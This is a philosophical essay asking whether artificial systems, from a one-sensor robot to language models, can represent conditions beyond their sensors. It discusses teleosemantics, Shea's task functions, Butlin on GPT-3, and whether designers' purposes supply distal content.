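# Distal and Proximal Content in Artificial Agents: Can a System Represent What Lies Beyond Its Sensors?

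## What distal and proximal content are, and why a designer's specification matters

A state inside a person, an animal or a machine has distal content when it is about something in the world beyond the sensors, such as a wall ten centimetres away. It has proximal content when it is about conditions at the system's own input surface, such as the number a sensor returns. Philosophers first worried about this difference in human and animal perception. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace the worry back at least to David Armstrong in 1968 and Fred Dretske in 1981. Robots and trained neural networks raise a further difficulty, because engineers often specify their whole task in terms of sensor readings, pixel arrays, strings of tokens or a reward signal, and leave out the world those signals come from. Many philosophers hold that what a system represents depends on its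 function. If they are right, a machine specified this way may have no states about the world beyond its sensors.

### Content, vehicles and mistakes

Cognitive scientists explain how a system performs a task by positing items inside it that stand for other things, often things outside it, and then working out how computations over those items could produce the performance. Martínez (2025) introduces the term "representation" this way in *Mental Representation*, and applies it to artificial systems as well as humans and animals. The vehicle is the physical state that stands for something, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, a pattern of activation in a network, or a bit in a robot's memory. The representational content is what the vehicle is about. Researchers in neuroscience and AI do not agree on what "representation" means or how to use the word, according to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro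 to the Symposium*, the preface to a collection on representation in those fields.

Most theories of content try to respect the idea that a state's content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny, which is true if today is sunny. If the same state were instead a belief that today is hot, it would be false on a sunny but cold day. An earlier edition of the entry gives an example of error, in which you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street from the corner of your eye and take it for a cat. The vehicle is whatever went on in your brain, the content is "cat", and you misrepresented the paper by applying that content to it. Many philosophers go further and hold that a system must be capable of such mistakes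 to represent anything.

The simplest account of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't meet this requirement. Crumpled paper caused your cat-state, so on this account the state meant "cat or crumpled paper" all along, and you made no mistake. The cause of any other apparent error would likewise become part of what the state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

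Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a representation's content depends on the functions of the states or systems that produce or use it. These theories allow for error because things can fail to perform their functions. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, when paper sets off a state whose function is to track cats, the state fails to perform that function, and this failure is the mistake. For organisms, defenders of teleosemantics usually rely on etiological functions, which a thing has because of what selection or reinforcement favoured in its history. Artefacts seem to get their functions more simply. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designer or user intended it to do that.

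### The worm, the retina and the worm's properties

Functions allow for misrepresentation, but they do not by themselves settle how far out in the world a state's content lies. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates this with a familiar example, the T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain, which worms reliably activate. Light reflected from the worm makes a worm-shaped pattern on the retina, the optic nerve carries a signal inward, and the cells fire. If natural selection favoured toads whose cells fired at worms, it also favoured toads whose cells fired at worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since toads had no other way of responding to a worm by sight. That leaves open whether the firing represents the worm or the pattern. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a distal cause rather than the proximal signal through which that cause acts.

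The distality problem is easy to confuse with another dispute about the same toad, over which property the toad represents the thing in front of it as having. Karen Neander holds that the firing represents a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, while others favour an edible snack or simply a worm. They all take for granted that the state is about the thing in front of the toad. Garson calls the dispute over properties "vertical" and the distality problem "horizontal", since the distality problem concerns positions along a causal chain. An image classifier raises both questions, and answering one does not answer the other. We can ask which properties of things in the world one of its states is about, such as being a dog or having a furry surface, and we can also ask whether the state is about anything in front of the camera or only about a pattern in the pixel array,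 which is the distality problem.

Defenders of distal content can appeal to biology. Neander, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, relies on an asymmetry of means and ends, because selection favoured responding to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms and not the other way round. Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, looks at how the rest of the animal uses the frog's internal state. Since retinal images do not feed a frog, its prey-catching system needs that state to match food in order to work.

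Dretske was less confident about simple organisms. He considered an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. One can describe this as a mistake about oxygen, but one can just as well say that the magnets' function is to indicate local magnetic north, which they did correctly. Where an organism has only one route to the distal condition, Dretske found, in words that Garson quotes, "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level". Perhaps it doesn't matter if bacteria represent nothing, but the same ambiguity could extend to a person who sees a chair across the room. That would be a problem, because she plainly takes there to be a chair there, or she would not walk over to sit on it.

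### One robot, two specifications

A small robot with a single infrared sensor is in much the same position as Dretske's bacterium, with the difference that somebody designed it. The robot shines infrared light forwards and measures what comes back. Its sensor reads

s = 10,000·r/d²

where r is the wall's reflectance (1 for a white wall, less for a darker one) and d is the distance to the wall in centimetres. When s reaches 100, the software sets a one-bit flag, and the flag cuts the motors. The flag is the vehicle. What is it about?

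Suppose a robot's designers could write either of two specifications. Specification A, "stop when s reaches 100", is sensor-level because it mentions only the system's inputs, its outputs and relations between them. Specification B, "stop 10 cm from the wall", is world-level because it mentions a condition outside the system. Suppose also that the designers build two robots from the same parts with the same code, one for each specification.

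In front of a white wall, s reaches 100 when d² = 100, so both robots stop at 10 cm, which is a success under both specifications. In front of a wall with r = 0.5, s reaches 100 only when d² = 50, so both robots stop at about 7.1 cm. The robots still behave identically, but this is a success only under A, where the flag went up when it should have. Under B, the flag went up nearly 3 cm late, and if its content is "the wall is 10 cm away", it misrepresented the distance.

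A robot with only proximal content can still be mistaken. If a fault trips the flag at s = 50, the robot stops at 10 cm in front of the darker wall, which is an error under A but correct, by luck, under B.

| Case | Reading when the flag goes up | Stopping distance | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wall (r = 1) | 100 | 10 cm | correct | correct |
| Darker wall (r = 0.5) | 100 | about 7.1 cm | correct | error |
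| Darker wall, faulty flag | 50 | 10 cm | error | correct |

Both contents therefore allow misrepresentation, but in different cases. An engineer working to B would report the second row as a bug and look for a better sensor. An engineer working to A would find no bug in that row but would report one in the third.

The specification seems to settle whether the robot's content is distal or proximal, a question nobody could settle for the toad. Under B, Neander's asymmetry is explicit, because the designers chose a threshold of 100 as a means of stopping at 10 cm. Under A, the threshold serves no further end, or at least none that anyone wrote down. B does not settle the vertical dispute, however. Replacing "wall" with "obstacle" changes the robot's success conditions again, since a cardboard box now counts, but the content is distal on either wording.

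### Why information alone favours the signal

It is even harder to justify giving the flag distal content if we ignore the designers' specification and take the flag to be about whatever it statistically carries the most information about.

Call the state of the world W, the total signal at the sensors S, and the internal state M, and suppose that W affects M only through S. Mutual information, written I(M;W), measures in bits how much uncertainty about W goes away once you know M. The information that M carries about S and W together splits up in two ways:

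I(M;S) + I(M;W|S) = I(M;W) + I(M;S|W)

I(M;W|S) is the information that the state M carries about the world W beyond what the signal S already gives, and by assumption it is zero. I(M;S|W) cannot be negative. So the state carries at least as much information about the signal as about the world, I(M;S) ≥ I(M;W), which is the data processing inequality.

A case with numbers makes the gap concrete. Simplify the robot's world so that the wall is either near or far, each half the time. The sensor returns "near" or "far" and is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and M copies the sensor. Readings split evenly between the two values and M matches the reading every time, so M carries 1 bit about the signal. About the wall, M leaves some doubt, since it is wrong one time in ten. The doubt amounts to

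−0.1·log₂(0.1) − 0.9·log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

and M carries the remaining 0.53 bits or so. A better sensor narrows the gap and a perfect one closes it. Then M carries 1 bit about each, which is a tie, and no improvement to the sensor can push the wall ahead.

The inequality applies to the total signal, not to each sensor's reading. If the robot has three such sensors with independent errors and M follows the majority, M is wrong about the wall only 2.8% of the time. M then carries about 0.82 bits about the wall and only about 0.56 bits about any one sensor's reading, but it still carries the full bit about the three readings taken together. Philosophers who appeal to constancy mechanisms (processing that keeps an internal state matched to one distal property while the proximal signals for it vary) are in effect asking whether the combined condition on all the sensors is a serious candidate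 for the content.

Roche and Sober show that the trouble extends beyond mutual information. They examine theories that determine the content of a perceptual belief by causes and probabilities alone. In their causal chain, a remote cause leads to X (say, a dog), X leads to a proximal cause (a retinal state), and the proximal cause leads to the belief. Each cause raises the probability of what comes after it, and once the state of any link is given, earlier links don't change the probabilities of later ones. For each theory, they ask whether any assignment of probabilities would make X the belief's content.

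One rule is that a belief is about whatever makes it most probable. Roche and Sober prove that under these conditions the belief is always more probable given the retinal state than given the dog, so the rule never identifies the dog as what the belief is about. The same is true of the near-far robot, whose "near" state has probability 1 given a "near" reading and 0.9 given a near wall. Rules based on statistical correlation or mutual information also fail. Roche and Sober's proof for mutual information uses the data processing inequality.

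One of Roche and Sober's basic rules can assign a belief its distal cause, X, instead of its proximal cause. The rule assigns whatever is most probable given the belief, and they find a distribution on which that is X, at about 0.68, with the proximal cause at about 0.63. This is partly because X is the more common condition in their example. But the rule faces the disjunction problem, because "dog or fox" is more probable than "dog" whenever foxes sometimes trigger the belief. None of the 8 basic theories they consider, or the 240 hybrids of them, can solve both the distality problem and the disjunction problem.

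That is a strong result about a large family of theories, but it does not prove that statistics could never suffice. Roche and Sober build a rule out of squared probabilities that passes both tests. They admit that it looks strange and show that it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction problem, and they would like people to keep looking for a statistical rule. In the meantime, a theorist who wants distal content has good reason to add something to the probabilities, and teleosemantics adds function.

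### The argument from the specification

With functions back in the picture, the designer's choice between A and B looks decisive. The argument against distal content in a machine built to a sensor-level specification runs like this:

1. A state of a system has distal content only if the system, or some part of it, has a function that concerns conditions beyond its sensors.
2. An artefact has only the functions that its designers gave it.
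3. The designers of this artefact specified only what it should do with its inputs and outputs, so they gave it only sensor-level functions.
4. Therefore no state of this artefact has distal content.

It follows that the flag in the robot built to A is about s, if it is about anything, and not about the wall. The argument doesn't depend on the robot being simple, so the same conclusion follows for a network whose engineers specified only that it should predict the next token, or an agent specified only to collect reward.

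The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each of the three can be challenged. Premise 1 is stronger than teleosemantics requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes teleosemantic theories as holding that contents depend "at least in part" on functions, so other factors might give a state distal content even when its function does not. Premise 2 seems right for a trackpad but less so for a neural network, because training shaped the network's internal parts and no engineer chose what any particular one should do. Premise 3 conflates what designers wrote with what they wanted. The person who typed "stop when s reaches 100" presumably wanted a robot that does not hit walls and did not care about the number 100 for its own sake.

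If B makes the flag be about the wall, it does so through people's intentions, which are already about walls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain where aboutness comes from would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. The flag's content might then be derived, like that of a road sign, which means something only because people use it that way. Derived content could be enough for an engineer who needs to know when the flag is wrong, but not for a philosopher asking whether the machine represents anything in its own right.

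Researchers are still working on these questions for current AI. The Pioneer Centre for AI in Denmark lists among the questions of one research programme how a system's tasks relate to the objective functions on which developers train it, and what part the intentions of designers and users play in shaping the functions of its components. The main positions part ways at different steps of the argument:

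- One view accepts all three premises and the conclusion, and can draw on Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, who ties content to task functions, roughly the outcomes that a system robustly produces and that selection, learning or a designer's intention accounts for.
- A second view keeps the link between content and function but denies premise 3, because the purposes for which people design, deploy and use a system go beyond the text of its specification.
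- Those who look to training history deny premise 2, since on their account training can give a system functions that no designer wrote down.
- Agents trained by reward put premises 2 and 3 under strain together: the reward is a signal, but Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that such agents exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs, and in a robot those effects run through the world.
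- Defenders of constancy mechanisms can accept premise 1. Peter Schulte, whose version Garson discusses, keeps the link between content and function and adds the constancy mechanism as a further condition. For an artefact built to a sensor-level specification, a view like his yields distal content only if premise 2 or premise 3 is false, so that the mechanism has the function of responding to the distal property although the specification mentions only signals.
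- Those who credit text-only language models with an inner model of the world appeal to structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states preserve relations among things outside, and they deny premise 1 if they take that mapping to be enough for distal content without a function that concerns the world.
- Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content, and a view of that kind rejects what all the premises presuppose, namely that there is a fact about the content for functions to fix.

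## The view that a sensor-level task permits only sensor-level content

Anyone who accepts the whole argument from the specification needs a theory that links what a state is about to what the system is supposed to do, closely enough to distinguish a task about walls from a task about sensor readings. Shea offers a detailed theory of this kind. He developed it mainly for brain processes below the level of conscious thought and belief, but it includes a clause for artefacts, and some of his examples are machines.

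### What makes something a system's task

The theory starts from behaviour that looks aimed at something. In one experiment that Shea describes, people reach for a target and the experimenters secretly move it while the person's eyes are jumping from one point to another. The hand corrects its course and still arrives, even though the person noticed nothing. An output F of a system S is a robust outcome function of S if and only if:

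- S produces F in response to a range of different inputs; and
- S also produces F under a range of different external conditions that bear on whether it succeeds.

"Output" here covers bodily movements, actions and the consequences of actions, so an output can lie well outside the system.

The condition on inputs is strict, because Shea counts values that a mechanism treats alike as one input. A mechanism that responds in the same way at 19.5°C, 20°C and 20.5°C therefore has one input. If a rise in light level also sets it off, it has two. A ball that shakes itself until it rolls to the bottom of a crater fails the condition altogether, since it shakes regardless of its surroundings.

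Robustness alone doesn't give a system anything to get right or wrong. Imagine that an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop and the parts fall together into a machine that always drives to a certain spot on the bench. A later jolt makes it drive reliably to a different spot. Is that a failure, or a success at something new? Nothing about the machine so far answers the question, and Shea thinks history has to answer it. An output F is a stabilised function of S if and only if at least one of these processes has systematically stabilised the production of F:

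- evolution, where F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- learning, where F contributed through learning to S's disposition to produce it;
- persistence, where S is an organism and F contributed directly to keeping S in existence.

The word "directly" already implies that the task involves the outside world. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help explain why it goes on reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly.

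On Shea's account, F is a task function of S if and only if F is a robust outcome function of S and either F is a stabilised function of S or somebody intentionally designed S to produce F. The design clause is needed because people can build things that no feedback would preserve. Shea's example is a robot that finds its way to a power source by various routes and uses the energy to blow itself up. He admits that the clause yields only derived content. He also recognises that a programmer can bypass tasks by simply intending a database entry to stand for something.

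### Which correlation becomes the content

A task function settles what counts as success, and Shea works out the content of an internal state from how the state helps the system succeed. A state R carries exploitable correlational information about a condition C if R either raises the probability of C throughout some region, so that P(C|R) > P(C), or lowers it throughout some region, and does so for a single underlying reason. This requirement is very weak, since the robot's flag carries such information about the wall, the reading, and probably the voltage in some wire.

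Shea narrows down the relevant correlations by asking which ones play "an unmediated role in explaining" how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must work through an algorithm that the system's internal states carry out, and it can concern how a process stabilised the outcome, how the system produces it robustly, or both. A correlation between R and C plays a mediated role if the explanation must also cite C's correlation with some further condition. Otherwise its role is unmediated, and R carries what Shea calls unmediated explanatory (UE) information about C. On his account, R represents C if it carries UE information about C.

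He illustrates this with a toy machine that moves along a line and stops at a point T, where there is a power source. One internal register, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, changes at random until the machine happens to recharge, and from then on it keeps the value that led there. The machine computes the difference δ = t − r, turns δ into a drive signal a, and moves until δ is zero. Learning has stabilised the outcome of reaching T, so reaching T is a task function. (Shea also suggests that recharging gives the machine this function by keeping it running, but his persistence clause applies only to organisms, so learning is the safer basis.)

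If T is at 60 cm and the machine is at 20 cm, r should be 20 and δ should be 40. If a fault makes r read 5 too high, δ reaches zero at 55 cm and the machine stops short of the power source. The natural explanation is that r misrepresented the machine's position.

Although r also correlates with the activity of receptors at the machine's edge, it represents the machine's position along the line. The correlation with receptor activity helps explain how the machine reaches T only if we add that receptor activity correlates with position, while the correlation between r and position helps explain it without that addition. The content is distal because the task is distal. The machine has to reach T, and its position on the line bears directly on whether it does.

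Shea treats the frog the same way. The cell that triggers its tongue may correlate more tightly with a pattern on the retina than with a fly. But the frog's task is to catch flies, and the retinal pattern helps to explain a catch only because it correlates with flies. Since the strength of a correlation doesn't determine content on Shea's theory, the data processing inequality doesn't either, although it still holds.

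As a practical check, Shea suggests imagining each correlation a little stronger or weaker and seeing which change most affects the system's success. He regards the result as fallible evidence for the content, because the definition of UE information ultimately determines what the content is.

Some indeterminacy remains. The toy machine's t could represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching, and the frog's cell could represent a fly or a flying nutritious object. Shea accepts this because he thinks systems this simple draw no such distinctions and systems with more interacting parts will have more determinate contents. The indeterminacy doesn't matter for the distality problem, since all these candidates lie beyond the sensors. They differ in which property the state is about, which is the vertical question.

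### Two tasks for one robot

The flag of the robot from the two specifications goes up when the infrared reading reaches 100, which is one type of input, just as 20°C was. The robot meets other readings as it approaches but does nothing different in response to them. Stopping is therefore not a robust outcome function under either specification, so the robot has no task function and the flag gets no content by this route. Shea reaches the same result for the firing pin of a rifle and for the magnet-steered bacteria that worried Dretske. Saying that the pin represents a pulled trigger would only relabel a causal chain that we can already describe in full.

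The theory can be applied if the robot has a second sensor that emits a click and times the echo. From 10 cm away the echo takes about 0.58 milliseconds. The flag now goes up when the light reading reaches 100 or the echo time drops to 0.58 milliseconds, whichever happens first. The robot stops 10 cm from a white curtain, which returns the light but hardly any sound, and also 10 cm from a dark plaster wall, which returns the sound but only half the light. It gets too close only to a dark curtain, where it stops at about 7.1 cm, as the original robot did in front of the darker wall.

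Specification B still reads "stop 10 cm from the wall". Specification A becomes "stop when the reading reaches 100 or the echo time drops to 0.58 milliseconds". Assume for now that each specification states everything its designers wanted. Under B, stopping 10 cm from the wall is a task function, because the robot does it robustly and somebody designed it to. The flag's correlation with the wall's distance explains success on its own, so the flag represents the wall as 10 cm away. It misrepresents when the robot is in front of a dark curtain. An infrared lamp shining into the sensor would fool the robot, but that doesn't matter, because Shea does not require a system to distinguish what it represents from everything that looks the same to it.

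Under A the roles are reversed:

| Correlation | Explains success under A | Explains success under B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag with signals | on its own | only if signals correlate with the wall |
| Flag with wall | only if the wall correlates with signals | on its own |

The practical check gives the same result. Suppose that 5 in every 100 approaches end at a dark curtain. Under B the robot succeeds 95 times, and it would succeed all 100 times if its flag followed the wall's distance perfectly. Under A it already succeeds 100 times, and making the flag follow distance would reduce that to 95, because in front of the dark curtains the flag would go up before either signal had reached its threshold.

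If the task is defined only in terms of sensor states, explaining success requires no correlation with anything beyond the sensors, so UE information gives the flag no distal content.

Under A, the flag tracks a disjunction, one signal or the other, and Shea thinks disjunctions usually make poor explanations. A single ordinary thing, the wall, unites the two signals, but Shea's criticism of rival theories suggests that the flag isn't about the wall either. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of which are inside pitcher plants, and that finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plants explain why the frog's cues occur together, but spawning succeeds if there is water, with or without a plant, so he concludes that the frog represents water. The wall plays the same role under A as the plants do for the frog, because it explains why light and sound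 tend to arrive together, but success doesn't depend on it.

Under A, the flag still has either a clumsy disjunctive content or none. The case for none is fairly good. In Shea's view, representational explanation is useful because it connects many different signals to one condition or outcome in the world. Under A there is no such condition or outcome to connect them to, and the robot starts to look like the rifle again. So a sensor-level task may permit *at most* sensor-level content.

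Even "at most" is stronger than his own claim, because he presents his condition as sufficient for content, not as necessary. He gives a separate condition for map-like structures, and a label can also have content because a programmer intends it to stand for something. His theory therefore rules out only one way of having distal content under A. To rule out every way, one must add the first premise of the argument from the specification, that a function concerning the world is necessary for distal content.

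### Language models and the task of continuing text

That extra premise appears in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (Butlin 2021), which asks whether language models and chatbots could have the concepts needed to understand human language. Butlin considers GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a sequence, and a hypothetical chatbot that talks to patients about their symptoms and advises them what to do. Both deal only in text and have never seen skin or had a rash.

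Butlin holds that a system can represent skin, rashes or the colour red only if it contains elements whose functions concern them, and that those elements get their functions from the function of the whole system. He therefore infers what a system's states probably represent from what the system is supposed to do and what information it would need to do it. He acknowledges that such inferences are uncertain.

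The chatbot is supposed to reach a likely diagnosis and recommend suitable action. By far the most likely way to do that is to build a record of the patient, which might include a red patch on the calf or the fact that the patient lives in the tropics. The advice will tend to be better when the record is more accurate. So representing patches of skin helps the chatbot do its task, even though its only information about them comes from what people type.

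GPT-3 is supposed to continue a text in a probable way. Butlin argues that to do this, it needs to represent which words have appeared and in what order, and enough about the statistics of word sequences, and perhaps about syntax, to work out what comes next. On this view, it can represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

An obvious objection is that GPT-3 knows things, since it scored 64.3% on a trivia test without any helpful context or worked examples. Butlin replies that true sentences are often also likely ones. If the model answers "Richard I" when asked who was king of England immediately before John, it might represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences to this effect are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because he expects the model to also repeat common misconceptions.

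Misconceptions play the same role here as the dark curtain did for the robot. Usually, a model would predict the same next word whether it followed the facts or what people write. But where people commonly write something false, a model whose only task is to continue the text succeeds by writing the falsehood too, and an internal state that tracked the truth would cause an error. In Shea's terms, a correlation between an internal state and the facts therefore gives only a mediated explanation of successful prediction, because the explanation depends on a further correlation between the facts and what people write.

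The other objection is that people use GPT-3 for many things besides continuing text. Butlin answers by distinguishing proper functions from expedient ones. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided how somebody made or modified it, while an expedient function is a use that had no influence on its form. Using GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world beyond text is expedient, because its developers trained it solely on linguistic tasks, and Butlin thinks only proper functions bear on content.

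The same distinction limits the conclusion's scope. Developers of today's chatbots usually take a model trained to predict the next word and train it further on people's preferences among its answers. If they do this to make the answers accurate or the advice sound, then by Butlin's own test the resulting system may well have proper functions concerning the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also starts from functions but argues for the opposite conclusion about language models, because preference training can give them functions that involve the world, and even next-word training may do so in limited domains. The argument from purely linguistic tasks is strongest for a model trained only to continue text.

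Butlin addresses the chatbot's lack of eyes and skin separately, using social externalism, the view that the content of a concept associated with a public word depends partly on what the word means in the community. Someone who knows almost nothing about viruses can still think about them, because they defer to people who know more. A chatbot could get the content of "headache" from its users in much the same way.

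On Butlin's account, GPT-3 can't borrow the meaning of "headache" from the community that uses the word. Community usage helps to determine the content of a concept that a system already has, and GPT-3 has no function that would call for representing headaches. Someone who thinks that using a public word is enough to inherit its meaning will reject the requirement that a system have such a function first. GPT-3's lack of senses would be irrelevant to that disagreement.

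### Does the explanation stop at the sensor?

The robot built to A stopped because a signal reached its threshold, but the signal reached its threshold because there was a wall. If a full explanation of the stop includes the wall, it may seem arbitrary to end the explanation at the sensor.

Shea's definitions supply an answer because they concern how the system manages to perform its task, which is narrower than why everything happened as it did on a particular occasion. Suppose someone removes the wall and shines an infrared lamp into the sensor instead. The reading reaches 100 and the robot stops, which counts as a success under A but a failure under B. The wall helped cause many successful stops, but under A the robot would have succeeded with anything else that produced the same signals.

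The view is harder to defend when the task is to bring about a reading. Suppose a robot can drive forwards and backwards, and its task is specified as "get the infrared reading to 100 and keep it there". The specification still mentions only a signal, but the robot succeeds by changing its distance from a wall. Driving forwards brings it closer to the wall, which raises the reading. In an empty field, driving forwards would not change the reading.

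Under a strict reading of the definition, the content is still the signal. The motor state's correlation with movement towards the wall matters only because that movement changes the reading, so the correlation is mediated. But the motor state correlates with changes in the reading only where there is a wall, and because of the wall. An explanation that mentioned only motor states and readings would leave out how the robot performs the task. The theory's preference for unmediated correlations is least convincing here, and a similar problem arises for any agent that earns its reward by acting on its surroundings.

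### Are the tasks themselves determinate?

The argument so far has relied almost entirely on a system's task to determine what its states represent. If there is no fact about whether the task ends at the sensors or extends beyond them, there is also no fact about whether those states have distal content.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, uses the example of a frog's cell that fires in response to flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. Each dependence is objective, and in its normal surroundings the frog exploits all three correlations equally. The correlation with nutritious objects seems more direct only to someone who has already described the task as getting nutrients. She concludes that the distinction between mediated and unmediated explanation reflects theorists' preference for transparent explanations, not a difference in the world. A theory that is supposed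 to explain content without relying on anyone's interests can't use this distinction.

All three of Egan's candidates are in front of the frog, so her example bears on the vertical question. But it extends easily to proximal content, because a certain pattern on the retina also makes the cell fire, and that is just as objective.

Shea has a good reply to the extended version, at least for frogs. Selection is a causal process, and we can't swap one property for another in a causal explanation just because the two usually occur together. Food keeps a frog alive. Its prey's being small and black doesn't, as he points out, and neither does a pattern on the frog's retina. So the frog's task has a distal goal that no theorist chose. Shea adds that he relies on objective explanatory relations, as every science does, and that if explanation turned out to depend on our interests, chemistry and physiology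 would have the same problem. Egan grants that the correlations are objective but objects that there are too many of them. Once feeding is the task, though, the retinal pattern can explain the frog's success only with the help of a further correlation, while food needs none, and this follows from what nourishes frogs.

Neither robot has an equivalent of food, so only the designers' intentions make one robot's task concern the wall and the other's concern its sensors. Egan's remark that directness depends on a prior specification of the task is literally true of these robots. It is less damaging here, though, because the designers fixed the specification before anyone tried to explain the robots, so it is not merely the theorist's preference. The drawback, which Shea accepts for design in general, is that the content is derived from the designers' intentions.

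Egan's second objection is that we could drop talk of content without losing any explanation. She agrees that many different signals can lead to the same outcome in the world through one internal state, and that a description of the signals alone would miss this pattern. But she thinks we can state the pattern by saying that the internal state correlates with the distal condition, and that adding that it *represents* the condition is a convenience. Shea anticipated this and replied that anyone who says so grants him everything he needs except the label, while Egan insists that they disagree about more than a label. The conditional result hardly depends on who is right, because whatever we call the flag, a good explanation of the robot's success mentions the wall under B but not under A.

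Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, argues against the emphasis on success. He says that cognitive science tries to model the processes that make human behaviour depart from chance, and that whether the behaviour succeeds usually doesn't matter to the model. For example, people throw broken can-openers across the room, and they refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces even when they know it's fudge. Explanations of such behaviour will surely mention representations, but it's hard to say what would count as success.

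If Rupert is right, the absence of a distal success condition doesn't show that distal content is absent, and the inference from a sensor-level task to sensor-level content is doubtful. In his response, Shea takes Rupert to be charging him with too narrow an understanding of what the cognitive sciences explain. Shea's book leaves him room to concede the point, because it offers sufficient conditions for one large class of cases and is openly pluralist, so other behaviour could call for another account. But anyone who uses the theory to *deny* that a machine has distal content can't concede this so easily, since the other account might apply to the machine.

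Rupert also doubts that brains have many determinate functions, because their operations are noisy, interfere with one another, and are often assembled on the fly. He thinks the functions most likely to be stable and precise are the narrowest ones, such as computing retinal disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. That would count against distal content, because a difference between two retinal images is proximal. Shea can reply that robustness and stabilisation come in degrees, and that an outcome such as getting food can be the clear target of selection even when the mechanisms that produce it are messy. This reply applies less well to artificial networks, because the most exact statement of their task is usually the training objective, which is often defined only in terms of inputs and outputs.

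Shea's example of a trained network shows how much the content of a representation depends on how the task is described. ALCOVE is a small network that sorts objects into two categories by features such as brightness and size. Its middle layer contains nodes that each respond to one particular object. Shea supposes that the network was trained to put objects into the right boxes, and he lists what activity in such a node makes more probable: a certain pattern at the input nodes, certain visible features, the presence of that particular object, and so on, up to the object's landing in box A. He takes the content to be the particular object, because the network first recognises which object it has and then looks up where that object goes.

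Suppose instead that the trainers never handled any objects. They had a file of numbers and a file of labels, and they adjusted the network until it gave the right label for each row. The middle layer could end up exactly the same. But if the whole task was to match rows to labels, the node's correlation with a pattern at the input is enough to explain the network's success, while its correlation with an object explains nothing until we add that the numbers came from objects. Whether the node represents an object therefore depends on whether the trainers' task was to sort objects or to label rows, and many people who train networks on files of numbers would say they were doing both.

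## The view that the purposes of designers and users supply distal content

People who train a network on a file of numbers can say they are both labelling rows and sorting objects, because they label the rows in order to sort the objects. A defender of distal content can therefore reject premise 3 of the argument from the specification, according to which the designers gave the machine only the task they wrote down.

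### Specification, purpose and later use

The engineer of the one-sensor robot built to specification A, "stop when s reaches 100", might have wanted it to stay at least 5 cm from walls and picked 100 because it seemed safe. In front of the wall with reflectance 0.5, the robot stops at about 7.1 cm, which meets her goal. But if a wall has a reflectance of only 0.16, the reading doesn't reach 100 until the robot is 4 cm away, so at 4.5 cm the flag is still down even though the robot is already too close. Neither stop is an error under A, and both are errors under B because neither is at 10 cm. Given what the engineer wanted, only the stop at 4 cm is an error.

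She never wrote this purpose down, but her reaction to the stop at 4 cm is good evidence of it. If she lowers the threshold to 60, the robot stops about 5.2 cm from the same wall. An engineer who cared about 100 itself would call that a new bug, so if she calls it a fix, she was using the number as a means. Documentation can also provide evidence of purpose. *Transparency as design publicity* proposes that developers explain machine-learning systems by publishing their design, which includes "value" and "translation" as well as performance. A loss function, the formula that training minimises, seems to belong under translation, so reading it alone would reveal only part of the design.

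Users can have purposes that the engineer never considered. Suppose a paint shop bolts one of these robots down 10 cm from a line of painted panels and uses the flag to pick out the white ones. At that distance s = 100r, so the flag goes up only for a fully white panel. If a panel with reflectance 0.5 slips forward to 7.1 cm, the flag goes up and the shop accepts a bad panel. For the engineer, who wanted to keep the robot clear of walls, a flag raised at the same distance from an equally reflective surface was correct.

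One worry is that purposes form chains. The engineer wants the robot to stay clear of walls so that it doesn't get scratched, and she wants that so that customers don't return it and the firm makes money. The flag might then seem to be about the firm's profits. A defender can answer that the flag's content depends on what the robot itself is meant to do, which is stay clear of walls, whereas the firm makes the money by selling robots. This distinction isn't always sharp, since preventing scratches could count as something the robot does or something the firm does. But walls, scratches and profits all lie beyond the sensor, so the content is distal wherever the chain stops.

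### How a component gets a function that nobody gave it

Even if the robot's job concerns walls, it doesn't follow that the flag inside it does. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, tries to connect the two in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract. He proposes two definitions:

- An AI system has a system-level deployment function to X if agents design, deploy or use it to X.
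- A component has a component-level deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by F-ing.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. If one of its components helps it do this by carrying information about which city is Poland's capital, carrying that information is the component's function. Williams keeps the teleosemantic idea that a state represents the condition it has the function of carrying information about, so this component represents which city is the capital.

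In *Theories of Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas see theories of what technical objects are for as combinations of three basic accounts, which appeal to intentions, causal roles and evolution. In those terms, Williams appeals to intentions for the whole system and to causal roles for its parts, but not to evolution.

He needs the second definition because nobody decided what a given unit in a trained network should do. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure from the trained network. The procedure is so well understood that students in a first course often program it themselves, but nobody can survey the factors that govern the trained model's behaviour.

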